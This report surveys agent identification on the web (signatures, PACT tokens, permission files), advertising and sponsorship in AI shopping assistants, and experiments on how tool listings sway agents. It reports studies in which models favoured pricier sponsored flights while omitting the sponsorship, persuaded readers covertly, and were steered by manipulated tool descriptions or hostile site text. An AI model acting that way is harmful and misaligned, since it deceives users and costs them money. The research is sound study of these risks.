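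A valid signature shows who operates an agent but not whether the agent behaves well, so Cloudflare also keeps a list of agents. In August 2025, Lee's *The age of agents* introduced a category called "signed agents" for agents that take instructions from individual users. The first four were ChatGPT agent, Browserbase, Anchor Browser and Goose, an open-source agent from the payments company Block. Operators apply through a form and must comply with Cloudflare's policy.

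Visa and Mastercard adopted Web Bot Auth early. In October 2025, PPC Land's *Cloudflare partners with Visa and Mastercard to secure AI agent shopping* reported that both had based their protocols for shopping agents on it.

### Vouching for a visitor without naming them

Many people don't want every site they visit to know who they are. In June 2026, Cloudflare announced that it would develop Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. According to *Cloudflare & browser rivals back privacy token standard* (Tarre, 2026), a site issues anonymous tokens to users it already knows, and their browsers can present these tokens to other sites.

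A shop might issue a long-time customer a supply of tokens. When the customer's agent later visits an unfamiliar recipe site, it hands over one token. The token shows the recipe site that a participating site considered the visitor legitimate, without revealing the visitor's name. In similar existing systems, the browser disguises each token before the issuer signs it and removes the disguise afterwards. This technique, called a blind signature, keeps the issuer from tracking customers by matching spent tokens to the people who received them.

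The partners plan to submit PACT for standardisation. The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* describes PACT as a replacement for forced logins and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles visitors solve to prove they are human. Those puzzles work badly when the visitor is an agent sent by a human.

### Permission files

Signatures and tokens help a site decide whom to admit. Marro and colleagues propose a file, agent-permissions.json, for what an agent may do once inside. It follows the model of robots.txt, in that the owner publishes it at a fixed place on the site and agents read it. A kettle shop's file might contain these rules, in addition to some required details such as the version and author:

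```json
{
  "resource_rules": [
    {
      "verb": "click_element",
      "selector": "#search",
      "allowed": true,
      "modifiers": {
        "rate_limit": { "max_requests": 10, "window_seconds": 3600 }
      }
    },
    {
      "verb": "click_element",
      "selector": "#buy",
      "allowed": true,
      "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true }
    }
  ],
  "action_guidelines": [
    {
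      "directive": "MUST NOT",
      "description": "Open more than one account per customer."
    }
  ]
}
```

The agent may press the search button up to ten times an hour, and may press "buy" only after a person confirms. These are resource rules, which apply to particular parts of the page. The software that operates the agent's browser can check them before each click, so enforcing them doesn't depend on the model. The last rule is an action guideline, written in ordinary language because no single button corresponds to it. The agent's developer adds it to the model's instructions and must rely on the model to follow it. A file can also point agents to an API or MCP server, which Marro and colleagues consider nearly always better than clicking through pages.

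Marro and colleagues expect the permission file to suit sites that earn money by providing goods, services or information, such as shops, booking systems, research archives and government portals. They suggest that sites funded by advertising charge for access instead, because these sites lose revenue even when an agent follows the file's rules.

Marro and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in their proposal stops an agent from ignoring the file. They think most large providers would obey it, since an agent that follows the rules is less likely to run into blocks and puzzles, and a company that ignores published rules risks its reputation and possibly a lawsuit. Some people who run their own agents would still switch the checks off. Sites could then concentrate their defences on rule-breaking agents instead of blocking all of them. Marro and colleagues also built a library that reads the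 files and a tool that writes them. This shows that the format works, but not that sites and agent providers will use it.

A site can also use its written guidelines to influence an agent. Marro and colleagues warn that a hostile site could hide an attack in them, and advise developers to treat the text as untrusted. Rules that serve only the shop are a less obvious problem than attacks. The kettle shop could forbid agents to compare its prices with those on other sites or to use the "sort by price" menu, and an agent that obeyed these published rules would fail its user.

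### The case for identifying agents

Automated visitors cost websites money and often bring in no revenue. Lohe and colleagues report that AI crawlers request between a hundred and tens of thousands of pages for every visitor they send back. Much of this crawling is wasted. Galilee and colleagues found billions of requests from well-behaved bots for pages that had not changed since the last visit. Search Engine Journal reports that bots made 60.6% of the web page requests Cloudflare measured in the week to 10 August 2026. That total includes search crawlers and security scanners, so agents account for a smaller share. Agents are the fastest-growing part of automated traffic, according to Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026).

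In November 2026 Cloudflare listed 14 problems that personal agents create. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) notes that almost all of them fall on websites. When a Muse customer disputes a purchase, for example, the shop has to resolve it, even though it dealt only with Meta's cloud computer. Cloudflare sells remedies for these problems, so it has an interest in making the list long. But disputed orders and unseen advertisements also featured in Amazon's conflict with shopping agents, and small shops have fewer lawyers than Amazon to deal with them.

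If a site can't tell Muse users apart, it can stop one troublesome user only by blocking all of them. Cloudflare's new Hashed User ID lets the site act against a single account behind a shared agent. Identification can also keep sites from blocking agents by mistake. *Why Some Websites Are Blocking AI Agents From Accessing The Web* (Parvez, 2026) says agents sometimes fail because security software mistakes them for scrapers.

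### Who fails the check

Many automated visitors have no large company behind them. Cloudflare blocks unverified bots by default, and since July 2026 a verified bot can enter a site only if the site admits its category. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* considers the signatures useful but objects to Cloudflare's list of verified bots. To get a bot listed, an operator has to apply, comply with Cloudflare's policy and generate enough traffic, and Cloudflare removes the bot if the traffic stops. A student who runs an agent at home to compare train fares will never reach a volume threshold. The agent may still get through if it uses an ordinary browser and looks like a person, which gives its operator a reason not to identify it.

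PACT could exclude other visitors who have legitimate reasons to visit a site but may have no relationship with a company that issues tokens. rud.is's *The open web doesn't need another trust oligopoly* (2026) lists web archives, security researchers, users of uncommon browsers and users of Tor, a network that hides where its traffic comes from. The article also predicts that people will collect and sell tokens. Issuers might respond by requiring proof that a token came from an approved device, which would exclude still more visitors.

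Lee and Becker accept part of this criticism. They write that the trust they are building may not extend "beyond the users who can afford to be identifiable", and that small sources of traffic need privacy.

When an agent identifies itself, a site can treat it differently. Alvey (2026) argues in *One size doesn't fit all* that large publishers need to set terms for each AI company. One publisher might block only Perplexity because the two are negotiating a deal. Another might already have a deal with Perplexity and want to block OpenAI. Blocking a company is a reasonable way to get a better price, but the people whose agent stops working have no say in the negotiation. In its post on pay per crawl, Cloudflare raised the possibility of basing prices on how many users an AI company has.

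Prince has also said that sites may charge less to agents that explain why they are visiting (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO*). The explanation could be harmless on a news site, but a shop that learns the visitor needs a kettle today and has $40 to spend could show the agent a price of $39. The design makes this possible, though no study has caught shops doing it. An agent provider could check for it by comparing what its signed agent receives with what a person sees in an ordinary browser.

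### Open standards and the list of trusted agents

Cloudflare answers the charge of gatekeeping by saying that the protocols are open. Galilee and colleagues write that anyone can implement Web Bot Auth, PACT, MCP and x402, and that site owners can choose other companies for identity and payment. They describe Cloudflare as "one option, not the whole stack" and say its own products get no privileged route.

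Amazon's cloud division released charging through the x402 payment protocol two weeks before Cloudflare opened its waitlist, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare and AWS Embed x402 Agent Payments at the Edge* (2026). A foundation under the Linux Foundation oversees the protocol, and its members include Visa, Google and Stripe. Payment can substitute for identification, because an unknown agent could pay a few cents to enter a site that would otherwise refuse it. But one planned option for Cloudflare's Monetization Gateway is to charge only callers who have not logged in, so agents would have to pay to stay anonymous.

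Openness helps less with identity. Anyone can check a signature, but a site owner also needs to know whether to trust the company behind it, and few owners will research hundreds of agents. Most will probably use the list of trusted agents that comes with their network service. Lee and Becker call losing trusted status across Cloudflare's customers "a deterrent with teeth". This is useful against a scraper that lies about its purpose, but an honest operator whose application Cloudflare rejects also goes without that status, and an open protocol gives it no right of appeal.

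Competing lists would weaken this power if site owners could easily switch between them. A published standard for admission, with an outside body to hear complaints, would also weaken it. The permission file needs no list, so even the smallest sites and agents can use it, but site owners still need a way to stop agents that ignore it.

rud.is urges critics to get involved before PACT is deployed, through the Privacy Pass group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Cloudflare plans to take its wider work on agent identity to standards bodies too, through a new coalition called Trusted Agent Delegation. In November 2026, Rijo reported that Cloudflare had not named the coalition's members.

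## Shopping and advertising inside AI assistants

Cloudflare can keep an agent out of a website, but the agent's provider decides which shops and products the agent considers. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to Forrester's *Agentic Payments in B2C Commerce*. Users asked for a product or service recommendation in about 2% of ChatGPT conversations in 2025, a figure cited in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI first tried to earn a fee on the resulting purchases, then began selling advertisements. Both kinds of income give it a financial interest in what its users buy.

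### One sale in ChatGPT

On 29 September 2025 OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let Americans buy from Etsy sellers without leaving the chat. It ran on the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), an open standard that OpenAI developed with Stripe. Based on OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), the purchase of a $38 kettle would have gone like this:

1. The user asked for a kettle under $40, and ChatGPT showed products from across the web.
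2. The user tapped "Buy" and confirmed the order, delivery and payment.
3. ChatGPT sent the order to the shop's system through ACP, with a payment token valid only for that shop and that amount.
4. The shop accepted the order, charged the user through its own payment company and shipped the kettle.

The shop would have received $38 minus its usual payment costs and a fee to OpenAI. OpenAI called the fee small and said it did not affect the user's price.

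OpenAI had closed Instant Checkout by 4 March 2026, according to Forkast. OpenAI told CNBC that the first version lacked flexibility and that merchants would be able to use their own checkouts. Forrester attributes the closure to poor performance. Shops can still use ACP to send ChatGPT structured product data, according to Times of AI, but the user now normally pays on the shop's site. Companies can also take payment through apps inside ChatGPT, but Forrester found that most merchants with an app send buyers to their own sites. OpenAI collects no checkout fee on those sales, so advertising becomes a more important way to earn money from shopping questions.

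Google's equivalent is the Universal Commerce Protocol. Both standards cover what happens after the user or agent has chosen a kettle, but the assistant's provider still decides which kettles to show.

What other people write about a product can also get it into an assistant's answer. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues recorded the sources that assistants displayed with product advice. Editorial and review sites made up 57% of the domains ChatGPT displayed, but only 25% of those in Google's AI Overviews, which drew more on forums, videos, shops and manufacturers. A kettle maker therefore has more reason to seek reviews if it wants to appear in ChatGPT's answers, and to improve its own pages if it wants to appear in Google's. The displayed sources may not be the ones that shaped the answer, and the researchers call their classification of sources exploratory.

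Licensing also affects which sources assistants use. OpenAI and Google both pay for access to Reddit, and OpenAI has a deal with the publisher Axel Springer. A review site without a deal may have less influence on a recommendation, even if its tests are better.

### What providers disclose about ranking

When OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, it said product results were "organic and unsponsored, ranked purely on relevance to the user". It also said that merchants' fees did not affect the results and that products with Instant Checkout got no preference.

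The same announcement made an exception for ranking shops that sold the same product, where ChatGPT considered price, availability, quality, whether the shop was the main seller and whether it had enabled Instant Checkout. Paying the fee did not affect how different products ranked against each other, but it could help a shop appear ahead of others selling the identical item. OpenAI said the reason was the user's experience. Buying with one tap is easier, but a shop that declined to pay the fee could lose a sale to one that charged the same price.

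OpenAI compared ChatGPT to a personal shopper. A personal shopper who takes a fee from some shops has a conflict of interest, even if the customer pays no more. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI also announced a partnership in which Amazon, itself a retailer, would invest $50 billion, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. There is no evidence that ChatGPT favours Amazon as a result, and Amazon has restricted several of OpenAI's bots.

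*Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), says that Amazon does not tell users how its assistant, Alexa for Shopping, weighs Amazon's own products against alternatives. Users also don't know whether the assistant's recommendations reflect their interests, Amazon's profit margins or its advertising deals. Meta's agent, Muse, carries no advertising, but Meta is exploring ways to earn money from commerce. Google sells advertising in AI answers and runs a checkout standard, so it could earn money from a recommendation and also influence how the sale takes place.

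ChatGPT shows advertisements below its answers, separate from the text, according to an audit by Lurie and colleagues summarised in *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026). They are most common with requests for product recommendations, appearing in 10 to 14% of sessions. OpenAI extended them to 31 European markets in August 2026. The EU's Digital Services Act requires each advertisement to be labelled as an advertisement and to state who is behind it and why the user is seeing it. On 31 August the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under that law, a status that also requires independent audits and access to data for researchers.

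### Labels that reach only the model

An advertising label below an answer works if someone is looking at the screen. When an agent calls an outside tool through MCP, the advertisement and any label come back as text, which the model may leave out of its answer.

Pouryousef and colleagues measured how common advertising is on MCP servers. In November 2026 they contacted 332,130 server addresses and got a full response from 101,363. They sent test queries to tools that only read data and checked the results for paid content, without clicking any advertising links. They found evidence of advertising on 579 servers, or 0.57% of those that responded in full, and 226 of these returned advertisements during the tests.

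Of the 6,499 advertisements the researchers examined, 9.3% had an explicit "sponsored" label and 30% named the advertiser. About 42% had none of the five kinds of disclosure they checked for, which also included the reason for showing the advertisement and the commercial relationship behind it. About 65% of the links hid their destination, so an agent would have to open them to learn where they led.

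When the researchers changed a plain query to one about buying the same thing, the tools showed a substantially different set of advertisements, but each tool's disclosure stayed the same.

Many of these advertisements are affiliate links, which earn the tool's operator a commission if the user buys something. If an agent uses such a tool to find a kettle and the user buys it, the shop pays the operator, the agent's provider may earn nothing, and the user may never learn that anyone was paid. The kettle could still be the best match, since an operator can add an affiliate link to a result without changing its rank.

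Such advertising is still rare on public servers, but the true count may be higher because another 159,724 addresses required credentials, and the researchers could not see what those servers return. They also identified 173 advertising networks that target agents and assistants.

Pouryousef and colleagues propose that MCP results mark each paid item, using separate fields for the advertiser, the commercial relationship and the link's destination. The agent's software could then show this information regardless of what the model writes. If the agent buys without presenting a list, the information would have to appear in the request for approval or in the log. A dishonest operator could leave the fields empty, but the software could check them against the affiliate codes in the links.

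### When the instructions favour a sponsor

An agent provider can influence a purchase without an advertising slot by adding a sentence to the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request. Users don't normally see these instructions. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* with 23 models from seven families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

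The model played a booking assistant that had to recommend one of two flights. Its instructions encouraged but did not require it to favour airlines that paid the company a commission. The sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as the other. The researchers picked the sponsored airlines at random for each trial so that a model's bias toward a particular airline would not distort the results. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user.

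Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, models recommended it to 64% of users whose requests suggested they were well off and to 49% of those who seemed poorer. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

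In a follow-up, the researchers stated the user's wealth and the commission rate, then fitted this equation to each model's choices:

P(sponsored) = σ(α + β × (cheaper price − sponsored price) ÷ wealth + γ × commission rate × sponsored price)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The model's basic tendency to recommend the sponsored flight is α, β is the weight on the user's extra cost, and γ is the weight on the company's commission. Suppose a sponsored flight costs $1,000 and a non-sponsored one costs $550. The extra $450 is 22.5% of the wealth of a user with $2,000, but about 0.2% for a user with $200,000. At a 20% commission, the company earns $200 whichever user buys the sponsored flight.

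Most models responded to the extra cost to the user, but less consistently to the size of the commission. Some already recommended the sponsored flight so often that a higher commission could hardly raise the rate. When the user could afford only the cheaper flight, models still recommended the more expensive one in 21% of trials on average.

In another experiment, the user asked to book with an airline that was not a sponsor, and the researchers recorded whether the model brought up a sponsored alternative. GPT-5.1 did so in 88% of trials. When models mentioned the alternative, they left out its price 21% of the time on average and the sponsorship 65% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus, which had recommended the more expensive flight relatively rarely, left out the sponsorship 98% of the time. The researchers found no false statements about price, duration or stopovers, so the models misled users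 mainly by omission.

View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* objects that the cheapest flight isn't always the best, and that a wealthy traveller might happily pay more for a better airline. It also argues that the models simply followed instructions, so the test isn't evidence that ChatGPT or Gemini steers anyone. That is right about the deployed products, but the models did not follow every instruction. When Wu and colleagues told GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini to serve only the customer, both often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus without extended thinking recommended it much less often than before, whichever side it was told to serve.

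Davood Wadi and Yu Ma varied whom a shopping agent works for in *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?* (2026). A "sponsored" label normally makes an agent less likely to choose a product. Pouryousef and colleagues report that this effect weakened when the instructions said the agent served a booking platform. An honest label may therefore protect users less if the agent works for the company selling the booking.

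Users can protect themselves to some extent. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models. A short request for a neutral comparison table removed the preference for sponsored products in every model, except when the sponsored product was harmful. Users can easily ask for a table in a chat, but someone who tells an agent to buy a kettle and report back may never see one.

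### How well persuasion works on people

Wu and colleagues measured what models recommend, which matters less if people ignore the advice. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how people respond. In the study, 2,012 regular readers chose an e-book using either a search engine or one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing blindly would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

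| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Placed higher in search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Shown first in a chat, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

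Placing sponsored books first in the chat made no significant difference to how often participants chose them, compared with search. Telling the model to persuade nearly tripled that rate. Adding labels and a warning lowered it by about six points, which could be due to chance. Participants also received a detection score, which was the share of the books they named as promoted that really were, with zero for anyone who noticed no bias. Telling the model to hide its persuasion made it less effective but much harder to detect, and a company worried about complaints might accept that trade-off.

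The experiment shows that a chatbot can change what people choose, but it doesn't show that they chose badly. The sponsored books were selected at random, so on average they were no worse than the others. At the end, participants could swap their book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as everyone else. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping them fell by about five percentage points. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) warns more generally against treating a model's product choice as a measure of how well the user fares. The harm is clearer in the flight experiment, because the user pays nearly twice as much.

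### Few audits of real assistants

Researchers wrote the instructions in these experiments, and very few studies have tested whether the assistants people actually use favour paying sellers. Pouryousef and colleagues know of only one audit of advertising in a deployed chatbot, the study that found ChatGPT's advertisements below its answers. The placement of the advertisements doesn't show whether advertisers' money also affects the answers.

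Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues audited product advice more broadly in September 2026. They sent 117 real user questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google Search, three times each, from the Netherlands and without logging in. When recommending products, ChatGPT stated a personal preference, such as "my pick", in 79% of answers, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for Google's AI Overviews. The researchers did not test whether recommendations were paid for, but their findings show why an outsider would struggle to tell.

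It is hard to audit ChatGPT for a preference for sponsors, partly because its answers keep changing. The researchers compared pairs of repeated answers by dividing the number of products that appeared in both by the number of different products across the two. If two answers each name three kettles and share one, the overlap is 1 ÷ 5, or 0.2. ChatGPT's average was 0.18, although inconsistent product names make this an underestimate. A brand that disappears from one answer may return in the next, so an auditor would need many repetitions to detect a preference. The auditor would also need to know what ChatGPT would recommend without any commercial interest, which only OpenAI could test.

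The API lets researchers send thousands of questions cheaply, but it doesn't solve this problem, because ChatGPT's public interface and its API had only 12% of their displayed domains in common for the same question. The API also returned an average of 37 web pages per search, of which about three appeared as citations in the final answer. An audit of the API alone could therefore reach conclusions that don't hold for the interface consumers use.

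### A duty of loyalty

Lawyers and financial advisers often have a fiduciary duty to their clients. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) points out that conversational AI has no such duty and argues that a loyal assistant would at least have to disclose conflicts of interest. Genasci Smith and colleagues want to impose the duty on the companies that develop and deploy agents, especially in finance and healthcare. They think disclosure isn't enough because users can't see the options an agent rejected and may have no good alternative if they dislike the terms.

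In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner published a draft bill called the AI AGENT Act. Agent providers would register with the FTC, which would keep a list of those that met privacy and security standards. The bill would also prohibit an agent from benefiting its provider at the user's expense. It was still a discussion draft when Genasci Smith and colleagues wrote about it in August.

Existing US law covers part of the problem. The FTC requires people who endorse a product to disclose connections that might affect how much weight others give the endorsement. Genasci Smith and colleagues think this rule should apply to agents, but it is unclear whether the FTC will enforce it when an agent acts on its own. So far, the agency's cases against AI companies have mostly concerned exaggerated claims about what their products can do.

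A duty of loyalty would be hardest to enforce in ordinary purchases. If an agent buys a $38 kettle from a shop that pays a commission and ignores a similar one at $36, the provider can cite faster delivery or better reviews as the reason. A regulator would need to see the agent's instructions, the options it received and any payments connected to them. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) propose in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* that agents show their plans and actions step by step. They acknowledge that a model's stated reasons may not match how it reached its decision. A record of the options and payments would therefore be better evidence than the agent's explanation.

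### Agents that work only for the user

*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) proposes an alternative to platform agents, which work for the companies that supply them. Those companies profit from standing between buyers and sellers. An agent advocate would represent only its user. It could run on the user's own computer or in an encrypted private cloud, where the user could see and control what it did.

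Kapoor and colleagues expect platform agents to dominate unless someone intervenes. Google, Meta and Amazon already have the users, data and money, and an agent that has learned someone's habits over several years would be hard to replace. To prevent this, they call for capable open models that no platform can withdraw, public funding for computing power, common standards for communication between agents, and competition rules that stop platforms from blocking rival agents. Credentials would identify trustworthy agents, and independent clearing houses would check transactions for fraud and collusion.

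Kapoor and colleagues accept that platform agents may be more convenient than advocates, and that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an AI system stays loyal to its user. They also accept that a company that starts by building advocates may later decide to earn money from sellers. Even so, they argue that any movement towards advocates would help. They think agents have a better chance than earlier attempts to weaken platforms, because an agent can spare its user the trouble of switching between services.

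The change of business model is a serious risk, because commissions could bring in a lot of money. Suppose an agent places $400 of orders a month for its user and shops pay a 5% commission, an invented rate:

$400 × 0.05 = $20 a month

That is what OpenAI charges for the cheapest subscription that includes its Dots agents. An advocate that refused commissions would have to charge its user more, find public money or manage on half the income. Cheaper models would reduce its costs, but it would still be tempted to take commissions because they would add just as much to its income. People who couldn't afford an advocate would probably use a free agent funded by sellers, and they may also be least able to afford a needlessly expensive flight.

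An agent acting for a shopper also needs access to online shops. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that regulators stop platforms from blocking agents on the pages people use, and perhaps require APIs for authorised agents. In *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights*, Boulos (2025) argues for a legal right to use any tool to reach one's data and the services one depends on. He thinks antitrust law isn't enough because refusing access is common across the industry, not just among monopolies. Boulos works for Imbue, which builds tools for AI agents and would benefit from such a right.

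Boulos cites the ACCESS Act, a bill in Congress that would require large platforms to provide interfaces for outside agents. As he describes it, the agents could examine and potentially remove the personal data a platform holds. That would help someone delete an old shopping history, but it would not let an agent make purchases. The American right to bank data doesn't let an agent make purchases either.

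Without a broader right, advocates can work only with shops that consent or fail to block them. Running on the user's computer would give them some protection under the Ninth Circuit's ruling on Perplexity, but not against technical blocks or a shop's terms. Kapoor and colleagues want advocates to retrieve a platform's content while avoiding its tracking and targeted advertisements, which gives sites funded by advertising a particular reason to refuse them. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that agents could pay small amounts for content instead.

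A right of access would also need limits to protect security and other people's privacy. An independent test could set these limits fairly if the platform's own agent had to meet them too. If some shops still refused access to a user's advocate, the advocate could tell the user which shops it couldn't check.

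## Tool directories: experiments on what makes an agent pick one tool over another

Even an agent whose provider earns nothing from sellers may pick its tools from a directory where suppliers write their own entries. Suppose a user asks for a kettle under $40, and the agent finds five product-search tools in the directory. It picks one based on the descriptions and gets only that tool's results. The tool's supplier gains the traffic and any fee per call or commission on a sale, so a listing also serves as an advertisement written for a language model.

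*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that MCP, the protocol behind most of these tools, does not validate tool descriptions, which suppliers write as free text. Near-duplicates are also common, so agents have to choose between similar tools. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) analysed data on 367,174 tools from five directories and found 169 different entries named `send_email`, which between them used 78 different sets of input fields.

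### Praise and position in the list

In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) tested whether ordinary sales language changes which tool a model picks. In each trial, the model received a request, such as a weather forecast for a city, and two tool listings, and had to call one and only one of the tools. The listings differed in one respect, such as a sentence of praise, and filler sentences kept their lengths similar. Wang also ran each pair in reverse order to separate the effect of wording from the effect of position in the list.

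The main studies used two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. Wang preregistered the studies, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data to avoid picking a flattering analysis afterwards. The record is a dated entry in Wang's own repository rather than one held by an outside body. Wang also locked the analysis on 11 kinds of task before running it once on three held-out kinds. To save money, Wang ran the praise tests on GPT-5.4-mini for only three of the 11.

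The table shows how much each addition raised a tool's chance of selection, in percentage points.

| Added to the description | Example | Nano | Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superlative | "A world-class weather forecast tool" | +31 | +39 |
| Popularity | "popular" among agent developers | +18 | +16 |
| Authority | "Vouched for by well-known software architects" | +7 | +24 |
| Promised outcome | "Leave your users delighted" | +6 | +4 |
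| All four kinds of praise | | +44 | +43 |
| Checkable specification | "Forecast grid resolution 9 km" | +28 | +40 |

Combining all four kinds of praise raised nano's rate of picking the tool from 53 to 96%, and mini's from 47 to 90%. On the held-out tasks, the gains were 35 points for nano and 31 for mini. No single kind of praise had a clear effect on those tasks, but the test was too small to detect effects below about 16 points. The results are provisional until two blind raters confirm that none of the praise contains a checkable claim.

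A specification that a buyer could verify did about as well as one superlative at getting a tool picked. In an earlier, exploratory study with four models, Wang added invented statistics and endorsements to descriptions that already contained praise. This made almost no difference, although three of the models were already picking the praised tool nearly every time. A supplier can apparently gain most of the benefit of promotional wording without making any claim that someone could prove false.

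Position mattered even more than praise. When the two listings were identical, a tool's chance of selection was about 72 points higher in first place than in second, for both models. The two shares add up to 100%, so:

first − second = 72

first = (100 + 72) ÷ 2 = 86%

Out of 1,000 requests, about 860 would go to the tool listed first and 140 to an identical tool listed second. If each call earned a cent, the first tool's supplier would collect $8.60 and the second's $1.40 for the same service. On the held-out tasks, the gap was 65 percentage points for nano (a split of about 825 to 175) and 35 for mini (about 675 to 325).

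Strong praise can make up for being listed second. Nano picked a tool with all four kinds of praise 98% of the time when the tool was listed second, compared with 76% for a plain tool listed first. For mini, the two figures were 82% and 86%, too close to tell apart. Order also stopped mattering when the listings included a clear reason to choose one tool, such as the other covering the wrong country.

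The exploratory study covered more models, and all five that Wang compared usually picked a tool with a sales-heavy description over one with a neutral description, from about 68% of trials for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 95% for DeepSeek-V3. These percentages are less reliable than the preregistered results, because the sales text was also longer and hinted at better performance, and Wang had chosen tasks that showed large effects in earlier runs. In a directory of five tools, three of four models picked the sales-heavy one every time, regardless of its position. Claude picked it in 47% of trials, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

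Wang also tested real listings. Given Brave Search's own sales copy and a listing for DuckDuckGo, GPT-5.4-mini picked Brave in 97.5% of trials, while Claude split evenly between the two. GPT-5.4-mini's preference may also reflect prior knowledge of the brands, not just the wording. A second set of real listings gave mixed results.

### When praise beats fitness for the task

Praise did not help a tool that lacked the region or language the request needed. When the user wanted a forecast for Nairobi, neither nano nor mini ever picked a tool that covered only the United States, however much it was praised.

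The models were easier to mislead about numbers. When a tool's limit was too small for the task, stacked praise raised nano's rate of picking it from 16% to 51%, and mini's from 0% to 21%. The table gives nano's results by task, and the last two tasks are from the held-out set.

| The task needs | Limit of the weaker tool | Picks it without praise | Picks it with praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 300 MB file | 5 MB | 50% | 80% |
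| 15 search results | 5 | 8% | 68% |
| A meeting for 40 people | 5 | 5% | 35% |
| An email to 120 people | 3 | 0% | 20% |
| A program that runs for 5 minutes | 10 seconds | 8% | 50% |
| A table of 250,000 rows | 1,000 | 3% | 13% |

Nano did worst where the comparison took more than reading one number. For example, the better file tool stated its limit in gigabytes, while the request was in megabytes. In web search, the shortfall was small. Of these tasks, mini failed only on web search, where it picked the weaker tool in 43% of trials, but Wang did not give mini the file and email versions. Six tasks are too few to establish the cause, and Wang separated numerical limits from the others only after seeing the data.

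Web search is the task most like shopping among these. An agent that should compare 15 kettles might call a praised tool that returns only five.

When a tool demanded personal data it didn't need, praise made the models at most 3 points more likely to pick it. But the requests in that test stated that the task required no personal data, which people rarely say.

### Other experiments on the same choice

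Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, asked how evenly models divide their requests among real tools that can all do the job. They assembled ten groups of five interchangeable APIs, for tasks such as weather forecasts and finding the coordinates of an address, with 100 requests per group. Each request ran five times, so that every tool came first once. An unbiased model would pick each tool 20% of the time, and the researchers measured the distance from that even split:

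bias = ½ × (|share of tool 1 − 20%| + … + |share of tool 5 − 20%|)

Blankenstein and colleagues measured bias as the proportion of requests that would have to move to make the split between tools even. If a model sent 60% of requests to one of five tools and 10% to each of the others, its bias would be ½ × (40% + 4 × 10%) = 40%. They calculated this once for the tools and once for the positions in the list, then averaged the two. The seven models, all from 2025 or earlier, scored between 25% and 38%. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models were less biased.

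Five of the seven models tended to favour the same tools, so a supplier that one company's agent neglects may also do badly with competing companies' agents. Part of this preference can come from training. When the researchers trained a small model further on text about one tool, the share of trials in which it picked that tool rose from 0.6% to about 13%. A company with many web pages about its product may have a similar advantage, which would not show in any listing.

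In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested how much a supplier could gain by rewriting its tool's name and description to attract agents. Among five tools, the rewritten tool's average share of selections rose from about 20% to between 34% (Llama 3.1) and 82% (DeepSeek's model). A fixed paragraph of stock claims worked even better than the rewriting with five of the six models. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, had already found that edited descriptions could make GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model use a tool up to ten times as often. Both studies tried to push the models as far as possible, so their results are better evidence of what a determined supplier could achieve than of the effect of typical listings.

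In August and September 2026, Li, Qiao and Gao tested which part of a tool's listing matters most, using five models and five tasks, including sending an email and placing an order. In the main comparisons, they changed one element at a time (the server's name, the tool's name, the description or the input fields). The input fields had the largest and most consistent effect. When an email tool called its recipient field `recipient_id` instead of `to`, the models picked it over an otherwise identical tool in only 1 to 10% of trials. When the field was called `receiver`, they picked it in 35 to 51%, closer to an even split. A plausible reason is that `recipient_id` suggests an account number instead of an email address, in which case avoiding it was a reasonable precaution.

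To separate these effects from position, Li, Qiao and Gao fitted this equation to the choices:

P(tool i) = exp(β × xᵢ + γᵢ) ÷ Σ exp(β × xⱼ + γⱼ)

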